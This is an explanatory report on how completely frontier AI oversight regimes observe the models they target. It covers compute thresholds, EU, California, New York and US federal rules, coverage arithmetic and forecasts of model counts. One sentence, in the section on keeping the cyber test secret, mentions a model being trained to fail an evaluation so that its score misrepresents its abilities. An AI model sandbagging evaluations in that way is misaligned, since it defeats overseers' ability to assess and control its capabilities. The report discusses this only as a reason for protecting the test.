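# Completeness and coverage in monitoring frontier AI

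## What coverage means and how it is calculated

Monitoring frontier AI means tracking the most capable AI models: which ones exist, who builds them, on what hardware, and what they can do. Several governments now have laws for this purpose, and public institutes, outside researchers and the developers themselves do much of the work. Monitoring is incomplete because some models fall outside the rules, some developers never report, and testers have neither the time to examine every model nor tests for every capability. Coverage is the share of its intended targets that a monitoring regime (the rules and the bodies that apply them) observes. Epidemiologists and official statisticians have used this idea for decades because they also keep lists of cases without knowing the total number.

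### Frontier models and who monitors them

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, unlike narrow AI, which does one job. In ordinary use, "frontier" also implies that a model is among the most advanced of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves.

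The usual yardstick for such models is training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure is a total and not a speed. An Nvidia A100 chip has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 of them. At that rate some 53,000 A100s would need a week to reach 10^25, the line above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. (Real chips run below their rated speed and would take longer.)

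The same model can fall above or below a compute threshold depending on how its training compute is counted. Developers keep training a model after its main run, and a recital of the AI Act includes the compute for that later training in the total. Heim and Koessler would exclude it, partly because it usually came to around 1% of the main run when they wrote, and partly because downstream developers repeat such training so often that re-measuring is impractical.

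Regulators can require developers to report to them. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), developers whose models exceed the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, and California and, from 2027, New York require a handful of frontier developers to report the most serious incidents. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Independent researchers use publicly available information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled a dataset of 500 large AI computing systems, largely from automated searches that returned more than 20,000 websites. Developers also monitor themselves. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits it to "evaluate our most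 powerful frontier models regularly", but leaves the company to decide which models are powerful enough and how often to evaluate them.

### The terms

The *target population* is everything the regime is meant to monitor, whether or not its rules apply to it. Models, hardware and capabilities are separate target populations, so a regulator with a good list of models may know little about where the chips are.

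A *threshold* is the measurable line above which a duty applies. It can be an amount of training compute, a company's revenue, a score on a capability test or a number of chips. Legislators have mostly chosen compute because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its release. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, and that compute is an even less direct one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. Some gap between the target population and the models above the threshold is therefore built into the design, and better enforcement will not close it.

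The *register* is the list of models, developers or facilities known to the regime. *Coverage* is the share of the target population that the regime observes, counted by number or weighted by compute or risk. *Completeness* is whether the register includes everything it should, and *correctness* is whether its entries are true. Both can fail together. A developer that understates a model's training compute makes a false declaration, and if the false figure falls below the threshold, the model never enters the register.

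Survey statisticians use a stricter standard, in which a sound list has one entry for each member of the population. *Coverage error*, a University of Michigan glossary entry, describes four ways a list can fall short of this: members with no entry, entries that do not belong, several entries for one member, and one entry for several members. AI registers look prone to the last two. When a developer updates a model every few weeks under one name, or sells it in several sizes, someone has to decide how many models to count.

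### Why the denominator is the hard part

Coverage is the share of all models that appear on a regulator's register. The regulator can count the registered models, but the total includes models it has never heard of. A register with 27 entries could therefore cover 96% of models if 28 exist, or 27% if 100 exist.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) addresses the same difficulty in its guidance on disease surveillance. It defines the sensitivity of a surveillance system as A/(A+C), where A is the number of true cases the system detects and C is the number it misses. Measuring sensitivity requires data on the true number of cases, which usually have to come from outside the system.

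UK business statistics are an example of how coverage is calculated. *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports that 2.6 million private businesses, 46% of the total, were on the UK's tax registers at the start of 2025. Officials can calculate that percentage only because the separate Labour Force Survey lets them estimate how many people trade without registering. Even then, the estimated total is 5.69 million, plus or minus 123,000. Nobody runs a comparable survey of AI models, and a later section discusses the substitutes.

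Much of the data on AI has no denominator. Mengesha and colleagues observe that AI systems, like pathogens, interact with "populations of unknown size", and that a raw count of incidents doesn't separate how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often a use does harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, draws on public disclosures, and its largest block of sources comes from a single research site, so it does not infer incidence or prevalence from its counts. Crash counts for automated cars have the same defect unless they are divided by exposure, such as miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) extends this point to deployed AI in general.

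These are counts of events, but a register of models has the same problem. It may grow because there are more models or because reporting has improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that participation in the Top500, a long-standing ranking of supercomputers, is voluntary, that cloud companies have little reason to take part, and that Chinese owners stopped reporting in 2022. The list still has 500 entries, so its length is a poor guide to its coverage.

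A monitor needs a way to record a search that finds nothing. The codebook of *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws, has separate values for "confirmed absent" and "coverage uncertainty", which applies when the search was limited. Mengesha and colleagues go further and give no estimate where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Either practice would improve an AI register, where a blank entry otherwise looks like evidence that nothing is wrong.

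### Coverage as a chain

Health researchers split coverage into steps. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, a history of the concept, traces the idea to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, who thought that measures of access alone missed too much. In *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* (RMNCH stands for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health), Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues (2019) start with everyone who needs a service and subtract those who never reach a clinic, those whose clinic lacks supplies, and those whose treatment falls short of the standard. In the studies they reviewed, adjusting for quality lowered coverage by an average of 10 to 38 percentage points, depending on the service.

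*Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) calculates the probability of detecting an animal disease by multiplying the probability that a herd is under surveillance, the probability that someone examines it in time, and the probability that the examination finds the disease. Each probability is conditional on the one before. The last can itself be the product of several steps. For foot-and-mouth disease in North Africa, veterinarians put most of these steps at 95% or higher, but thought that a farmer who notices a sick animal calls a vet only 70% of the time. The overall probability for these steps was 62.5%.

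The same construction works for frontier AI:

*End-to-end coverage = share of the target population above the threshold × share of those on the register × share of those that testers examine × detection probability*

Detection probability here means the chance that a test finds a dangerous capability in a model that has it. As an invented example, suppose that 40 models matter. Of these, 30 exceed the threshold, 27 of the 30 are on the register, and testers examine 18 of the 27, with a detection probability of 0.8.

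| Step | Models | Share of previous step | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 40 | – | 100% |
| Exceed the threshold | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| Appear on the register | 27 | 90% | 67.5% |
| Undergo testing | 18 | 66.7% | 45% |
| Dangerous capability found, if every model had one | 14.4 (expected) | 80% | 36% |

The regulator can truthfully say that its register is 90% complete, but the register covers 67.5% of the models that matter. If one of the 40 models, picked at random, had a dangerous capability, the regime would have a 36% chance of finding it.

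The chain can also be used to compare possible improvements. If the regulator finds the three missing models, completeness reaches 100%, but end-to-end coverage stays at 36% unless someone tests them. Testing all 27 models already on the register would raise coverage to 54%, and using a flawless test on the original 18 would raise it to 45%. Better registration and testing cannot raise coverage above 75% while ten of the models lie below the threshold.

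The proportions at each step can be multiplied only when each group is a subset of the one before. Amouzou and colleagues warn that separate surveys of each step can produce a later figure higher than an earlier one. An AI regime would have this problem if an institute tested some unregistered models by private agreement and counted them among the 18. The calculation also has to account for how often checks happen. In the animal-disease formula, a herd that inspectors visit every four weeks scores 25% for timeliness if the target is every seven days. A model that changes between tests would need a similar discount.

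A good test cannot make up for a weak step elsewhere in the detection process. Cameron and colleagues work through a survey of poultry for avian influenza that has a 95% chance of detecting infection in each infected flock it examines. The survey samples 100 of 233,770 barns, and its overall sensitivity is 0.029%.

### Counting by number, by compute or by risk

So far, each model has counted equally. The UK business register shows how much that choice can matter. It covers 46% of businesses but at least 93% of turnover (excluding finance). This is because unregistered businesses have no employees, and all businesses without employees, registered or not, bring in about 7% of turnover.

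Suppose each of the 27 models in the invented register used 10^26 FLOP, while the three unregistered models above the threshold used 2 × 10^25 each and the ten below it used 5 × 10^24 each. By number, the register covers 67.5% of the models that matter, and by compute it covers 96%. If assessors judge that half of all the danger lies in the 13 missing models, perhaps because some specialise in biology, coverage by risk is 50%.

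Weighting coverage by compute will tend to make it look high under any regime that sets its threshold by compute, because the models below the threshold are by definition those that used the least compute. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks.

Changing the population affects coverage as much as changing the weights does. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 10% of the performance of all AI chips, about 15% of the largest companies' chip stocks, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It is therefore a better sample for studying the largest runs than for estimating the world's total AI hardware.

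A safety regime would ideally weight coverage by risk, but risk weights are the hardest to justify. Cameron and colleagues consider a hypothetical country with 1,020 farms, where ten sentinel herds are monitored for bluetongue, a cattle virus. If the herds are placed at random, the chance of early detection is 0.93%. It rises to 22% if five of them are in a border zone of 20 farms, where the virus is assumed to be ten times as likely to enter first as in the rest of the country combined. This gain depends entirely on the assumed risk ratio, because if every farm carried equal risk, the border placement would also give a 0.93% chance. Frontier AI has no agreed risk ratio, so the reliability of a risk-weighted coverage figure depends on the judgement used to set its weights.

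### Missed models and needless entries

A register can also include models that do not matter. The CDC measures this with the predictive value positive, A/(A+B), where A is the number of reported cases that are true cases and B is the number that are not. Suppose the hypothetical register also lists nine harmless models that exceed the threshold. Now 27 of its 36 entries matter, so its predictive value is 75%. Its completeness hardly changes (36 of 39, or 92%).

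The nine entries that don't matter still lower end-to-end coverage, because they take up testers' limited time. If an institute can run 24 tests and spreads them evenly over the 36 entries, 18 fall on models that matter, and end-to-end coverage is 36%, as in the original example. If the institute could set the nine aside beforehand, all 24 tests would go to models that matter, and end-to-end coverage would be 48%.

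A model included unnecessarily is discovered when someone examines it, but a missed model may go unnoticed until it causes harm. This is a reason to tolerate a fair number of unnecessary inclusions, though how many depends on the testing budget. Lowering the threshold captures more of the models that matter but also more that do not. Heim and Koessler describe the same tradeoff, in which a low threshold risks covering too much and a high one too little. The choice of threshold makes a considerable difference to the workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26.

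## Which models and developers the law counts

The EU, California, New York and the US federal government each define frontier AI differently. The EU starts from models, while California and New York start from developers. A federal executive order covers models that are good at hacking, and the government keeps the test for that secret. The same product can therefore bring a company under one regime but not another.

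### The EU: models above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, wherever the provider is based. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and first supplies it commercially in the EU under their own name. The Act sorts these models into two tiers. The European Commission's rough guide for the lower tier is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, images or video. Providers in that tier must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, but only providers of upper-tier models, those "with systemic risk", must notify the Commission that a model exists.

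RGPD's *Article 51*, an unofficial copy of the classification rule, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the notification procedure as amended to July 2026, ties the duty to notify to the capabilities, so read literally it also covers a developer that reached the frontier with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In its narrower guidance, the Commission does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it unless it has designated their model. Whether a provider notifies therefore depends almost entirely on compute, and an unusually efficient model enters the register only if officials identify it themselves.

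A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the condition. Training on this scale requires a large allocation of computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. A provider that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before there is a model to test.

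Providers choose their own method of estimating. The Commission's guidelines suggest two, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. A common shortcut for the first is

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

where parameters are the model's adjustable values and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. With 120 billion parameters it comes out at 1.08 × 10^25, just over. The hardware method is the chip arithmetic of the previous section, adjusted for the fraction of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice, which is often an estimate. If a run comes to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the assumption that the chips reached 38% of their rated speed, it comes to 1.05 × 10^25 at 42%, so two honest calculations can put one model on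 opposite sides of the line.

The Commission also wants providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, unless the data are publicly accessible. It does not want them to count the compute that trained the model that wrote the data. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text with a much larger model and 7 × 10^24 to train a smaller one on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer must notify. If the same text were already public, the total would be 7 × 10^24 and the developer would not have to notify, even though the model would be identical. The larger model's own training is not counted in either case, so a small model can get much of its ability from compute that is left out of its total.

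### What counts as one model

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model, whatever the provider names each release. It says it chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good boundary between a minor update and a new model.

The rule prevents duplicate entries, but it also lets a model change a great deal without a new entry. Outsiders cannot always apply it because, as the Commission accepts, they may need unpublished details of the training. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI had published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary may be enough if Sol descends from Luna; otherwise, Sol's is missing. The lab could not tell whether Sol descends from Luna, and plans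 to treat such pairs as separate models in future.

A second rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission regards them as providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Its indicative threshold for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that means more than 2 × 10^25. A company could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, almost twice the amount that triggers notification for a new model, and still stay below the indicative threshold. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, much lower than the 2 × 10^25 in this example.

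The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach these levels today and describes the criterion as forward-looking. For now, the criterion keeps thousands of minor variants off the register with little loss of coverage. That loss would grow if later training became a larger part of what makes a model dangerous.

### Leaving the list and joining it

A provider whose model is above the threshold can send evidence with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the provider can do this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Safety measures generally don't help the argument, because in the Commission's view a model still presents a systemic risk even if they reduce it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees, they end when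 it informs the provider; otherwise the model stays in the upper tier.

A successful rebuttal removes a model from the legal class, but the Commission has already received the notification, so it may know of more models than any published list of systemic-risk models would contain. This gives better coverage than a higher threshold, because the regulator sees the borderline cases and decides on them. A higher threshold would leave those cases to the developers' own judgement.

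The Commission can also add models by designating them. It may designate a systemic-risk model that it learns of but was never notified about, or a model below the compute threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. According to the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

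The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can help officials find such models. The panel can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. Under the European Commission's *Recital 163*, the panel should do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the upper tier. An alert can lead to an investigation, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

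On paper, this is the strongest answer in any of these laws to the problem of unreported models, because it gives the regulator a way to learn of a missing model and the power to add it. Its effect depends on how the Commission uses that power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had postponed further rules on the designation criteria. The Commission can still designate models under the existing annex, but a provider just below 10^25 FLOP has little basis for predicting whether it will. The main threshold may also change. The Commission can revise it without new legislation, and a note in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

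### What the EU leaves out, and whether it has a list

The Act excludes models made only for scientific research and development, and models that nobody supplies or uses commercially in the EU. A model that a company uses only internally can still count in some circumstances, which a later section describes. Open-source models are exempt from some duties in the lower tier but from none in the upper tier.

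The largest exclusion is temporary. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because one pre-training run counts as one model, a release in autumn 2026 with a new name and new abilities may legally be a version of a model from early 2025. The Commission confirms that the transitional period can still apply to current releases. Until August 2027, then, a well-known model's absence from the register would not show that its provider had broken the law.

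Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for publishing the list. The Commission's overview of the obligations includes an email address for notifications but no list, and neither its general answers on the Act nor its answers on the guidelines give the number of notifications received. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect estimates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that between 5 and 15 companies worldwide have models above 10^25 FLOP. Several of these companies have more than one model, and some of those models may still fall under the transitional rule.

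Outsiders can partly check compliance in the lower tier, because providers must publish summaries of their training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found 39 such summaries and judged that another 20 models lacked one, excluding models whose providers have until 2027 to comply. If each summary stood for one model, coverage would be 39 out of 59, or 66%. The true share is uncertain, because some summaries cover a whole family of models and the lab compiled the list of missing ones itself. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or several others with recent models.

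The Commission also sees a gap in reporting. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks. This figure can't be used to check the lab's, or vice versa, because it counts companies rather than models. But the requests show that the AI Office can identify companies that haven't reported when the missing document should have been public. Missing notifications are harder to spot because companies notify the Commission privately and often don't publish the training compute on which notification depends.

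### California and New York: developers above 10^26 FLOP

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the same threshold appeared in an earlier federal policy and in SB 1047, California's previous attempt at a frontier AI law. It is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP requires a notice to the EU but does not bring its developer under SB 53.

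A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and provide the state with summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

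The revenue test spares small companies that could not afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because developers can also pay for training with investors' money. Two developers might each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, where one earns $600 million a year from subscriptions and the other has raised several billion dollars from investors but sold almost nothing. The first must meet the full set of duties and the second only the basic ones, though their models may be equally capable.

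SB 53 does not require anyone to notify the state that a model has crossed the threshold. California learns of a model from what the developer publishes or from an incident report, which members of the public can also submit. No state official can designate a model below the threshold, whereas the European Commission can. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

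New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law. It allows 72 hours for incident reports and requires large developers to register with the state. New York will therefore have a list of the companies it regulates, which California lacks. A list of companies is easier to keep complete than a list of models, because there are few such companies and their revenue is hard to hide, but it will not show how many models each company has.

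### The federal order and its secret test

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers models based on their cyber capabilities rather than their training compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking these capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A model without unusual hacking ability falls outside the order even if it was trained with more compute than any other or could help someone design a pathogen.

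Developers don't have to report anything. Under a voluntary framework, they can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. The order doesn't limit the NSA's assessments to models that developers ask about, so the Director could perhaps designate a model as covered based on other evidence, but that wouldn't require the developer to grant access.

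In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified ways such a scheme could leave gaps in coverage: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. These are failures at the register, the threshold and the test in the chain described in the previous section. Earlier voluntary arrangements had the first gap. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the federal standards institute access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not include every frontier company.

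Participation may be higher than the word "voluntary" implies. De Mooy describes a summer in which the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She thinks developers probably judge that resisting would be worse for them than complying. If so, the government may see most of the important American models, though nobody outside can confirm it. The pressure could also ease as informally as it began.

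### Should the test be secret?

One argument for secrecy is that a developer that knows the tasks in a test of hacking ability can train a model on them, or train it to fail them, so that its score no longer measures what it can do. Publishing a detailed test might also reveal which kinds of attack the government fears most and which of its defences it doubts. Similarly, if a compute threshold is published, developers can plan a training run to stop just below it. De Mooy, a critic of the order, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and that government review before release is reasonable in principle.

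De Mooy objects to how much else is secret. According to her, the White House has said it will not publish the framework, which was due at the start of August. She argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. To do that, the developer needs to know which capabilities count and how strong the evidence must be. It also cannot contest a decision without seeing the grounds for it. Customers are affected too, because a model they rely on can be removed from the market under criteria they had no chance to read.

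Export controls offer a model for combining public and secret criteria. De Mooy notes that for decades the US government has published the thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A similar approach to AI would use a public screen, based on compute or broad kinds of capability, to show developers whether to expect a review, and then a secret test to determine whether the law covers a model.

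The precedent is persuasive, except that developers know an encryption key's length in advance but often don't know a model's capabilities. Publishing the capability threshold would therefore make the rule fairer but not predictable. Only a measure known beforehand, such as compute, could make it predictable, and De Mooy regards compute as a screen rather than a definition of risk, since later training can change what a model does at little cost. The secret test would then be applied only to models the screen had caught, so it could clear the harmless ones but would not detect dangerous models that the screen had missed.

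Of the details the government keeps secret, the number of models reviewed is the most damaging to efforts to measure coverage. The public record would look the same whether the government designated no models last year or thirty. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would reveal nothing about the test, but they would supply the numerator of a coverage rate, and outside researchers could then debate the denominator. The trend has been toward less disclosure. According to De Mooy, days after the order the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

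Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with a binding one. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill (H.R. 6356) that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on transparency and security testing. De Mooy reports that the draft uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A federal law like this would bring back a public threshold and again miss capable models that use less compute.

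### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it counts | Threshold | Who reports, and when | Who can add an unreported case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The provider, within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an expert alert | Research-only models; until August 2027, models on the market before August 2025; most models below the line |
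| California, SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is similar from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | The developer, on release and after serious incidents | The public can report incidents, but no official can designate a model | Models below the line; for the heavier duties, developers with little revenue |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Classified | Nobody has to; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | The NSA Director decides what is covered, but cannot compel access under the order | Dangers other than cyber; developers that decline |

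These regimes set numbers for compute, revenue and deadlines, but none sets a numerical target for the share of models to be covered. EU law requires the Commission to publish a list of models but does not specify how complete it must be. The Commission could meet this duty by publishing every model it knows about, even if it had missed many others.

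## How the covered share shifts as training compute grows

Developers train larger models every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of models. Developers also find ways to reach a given capability with less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. A regulator that never moves its threshold may therefore register more models each year but cover a smaller share of the risk.

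### Forecasting the number of models

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started from a database of "notable" models maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation. A model qualifies if it is widely cited, expensive to train, heavily used, historically important or the best of its time on some test. The forecast draws on 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because the records for that year looked incomplete.

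The projection starts with how much compute the whole industry will use for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold. Giving the second figure three times the weight of the first produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. The projection then assumes that 40% of this compute would train models for release in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to serving users, running experiments and other work.

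The next step is to divide the training compute among models. Apart from one outlier, the largest model of each year used between 10% and 46% of that year's training compute, and the forecast allows 5% to 50%. Models within a factor of ten of the largest together used about 90% of the total, models in the next tenfold band about 9%, and so on. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would roughly hold. For each band, they drew models at random until the models used up that band's compute, and they ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range of results.

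Each band gets about ten times the compute of the band below it, but its models are also about ten times as large, so every band contains about the same number of models. Suppose developers spend 10^28 FLOP on training in one year and the largest run takes 10^27. The top band, from 10^26 to 10^27, gets 9 × 10^27 FLOP. A typical model in it uses about 3.2 × 10^26, so the band holds about 28 models. The band from 10^25 to 10^26 also holds about 28, so developers train about 56 models above 10^25 FLOP that year. If total compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, three bands lie above 10^25 and the total rises to about 84 models, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest run is still about 28.

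The forecast shows the same contrast. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns count all models released up to the end of the year, and the last column counts only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
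| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By median estimate, about 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. An institute that can test 20 models a year could test 91% of the 2025 models but only 42% of the 2028 models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the institute's workload steady, at a median of 14 to 16 models a year.

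The intervals understate the real uncertainty because they account for doubt about growth rates and how developers divide their compute, but not for the many smaller models missing from the database. When Kumar and Manning shifted compute towards smaller models to correct for this, the median number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 rose to 359, which is outside the original interval. Their 90% intervals contain all the counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the forecast was fitted to data from those years. The forecast also counts models worldwide, including some that no EU or US rule would cover.

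### Epoch AI's projection and the counts so far

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute used in the largest training run from the money invested in its chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then assumes that the number of notable models released grows by 18% a year, and that their training compute is distributed below that of the largest run in the same pattern as since 2010.

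Epoch AI's median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's medians for nearly the same first three dates are 7, 24 and 47, so the gap between the forecasts widens by 2028, when Epoch AI's figure is close to the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch AI's range is also wide. For the start of 2027, it runs from about 10 models if investment stalls and few developers can afford the largest runs to about 80 if investment booms and spreads.

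Both forecasts predict rapid growth, but they rely on the same database and so share its gaps. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Of these, 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of those also had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for models a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the largest. By the end of the decade, many models just above the EU's threshold could fall in that range. The method does better closer to the frontier. When Epoch AI applied a simplified version to data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by five models on average.

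The early counts fit Kumar and Manning's forecast. The database held 24 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, and their median was 23, though they had fixed the size of that year's largest model from the data. By mid-April 2025 the count was about 30, with two above 10^26. Six more models in three and a half months is a pace of about 20 a year, which would have brought the total to roughly 45 by December, in line with their median. But those counts are eighteen months old and cover only the first months of the forecast. A count for the end of 2026 would be a much better test, though harder to make because frontier developers have been publishing fewer details of their training, according to Epoch AI.

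### How a capability falls below the threshold

Meanwhile the compute needed for any given capability has been falling, as researchers find better model designs and training methods. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*years = log 10 ÷ log r*

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and that requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and will reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will reach that threshold after about 1.3 years. Any reduction would bring the requirement below a threshold of 10^26, such as California's.

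Neither rate is well established. The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate of 2.83, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites. Epoch AI put the range of existing estimates at 1.8 to 5.3, which would mean the requirement takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years to fall tenfold. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives a range of 1 to 50. At 1 the requirement never falls, and at 50 it falls tenfold in seven months. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60.

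The width of that range comes from how Ho and colleagues measured progress. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then fitted

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* the quality of the methods. To estimate *k* they needed models of different sizes built by the same method, and they had enough data for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Using one family at a time gives central estimates of four, five and twenty. The twentyfold figure comes from the newest family, and Ho and colleagues distrust it but found no good reason to leave it out.

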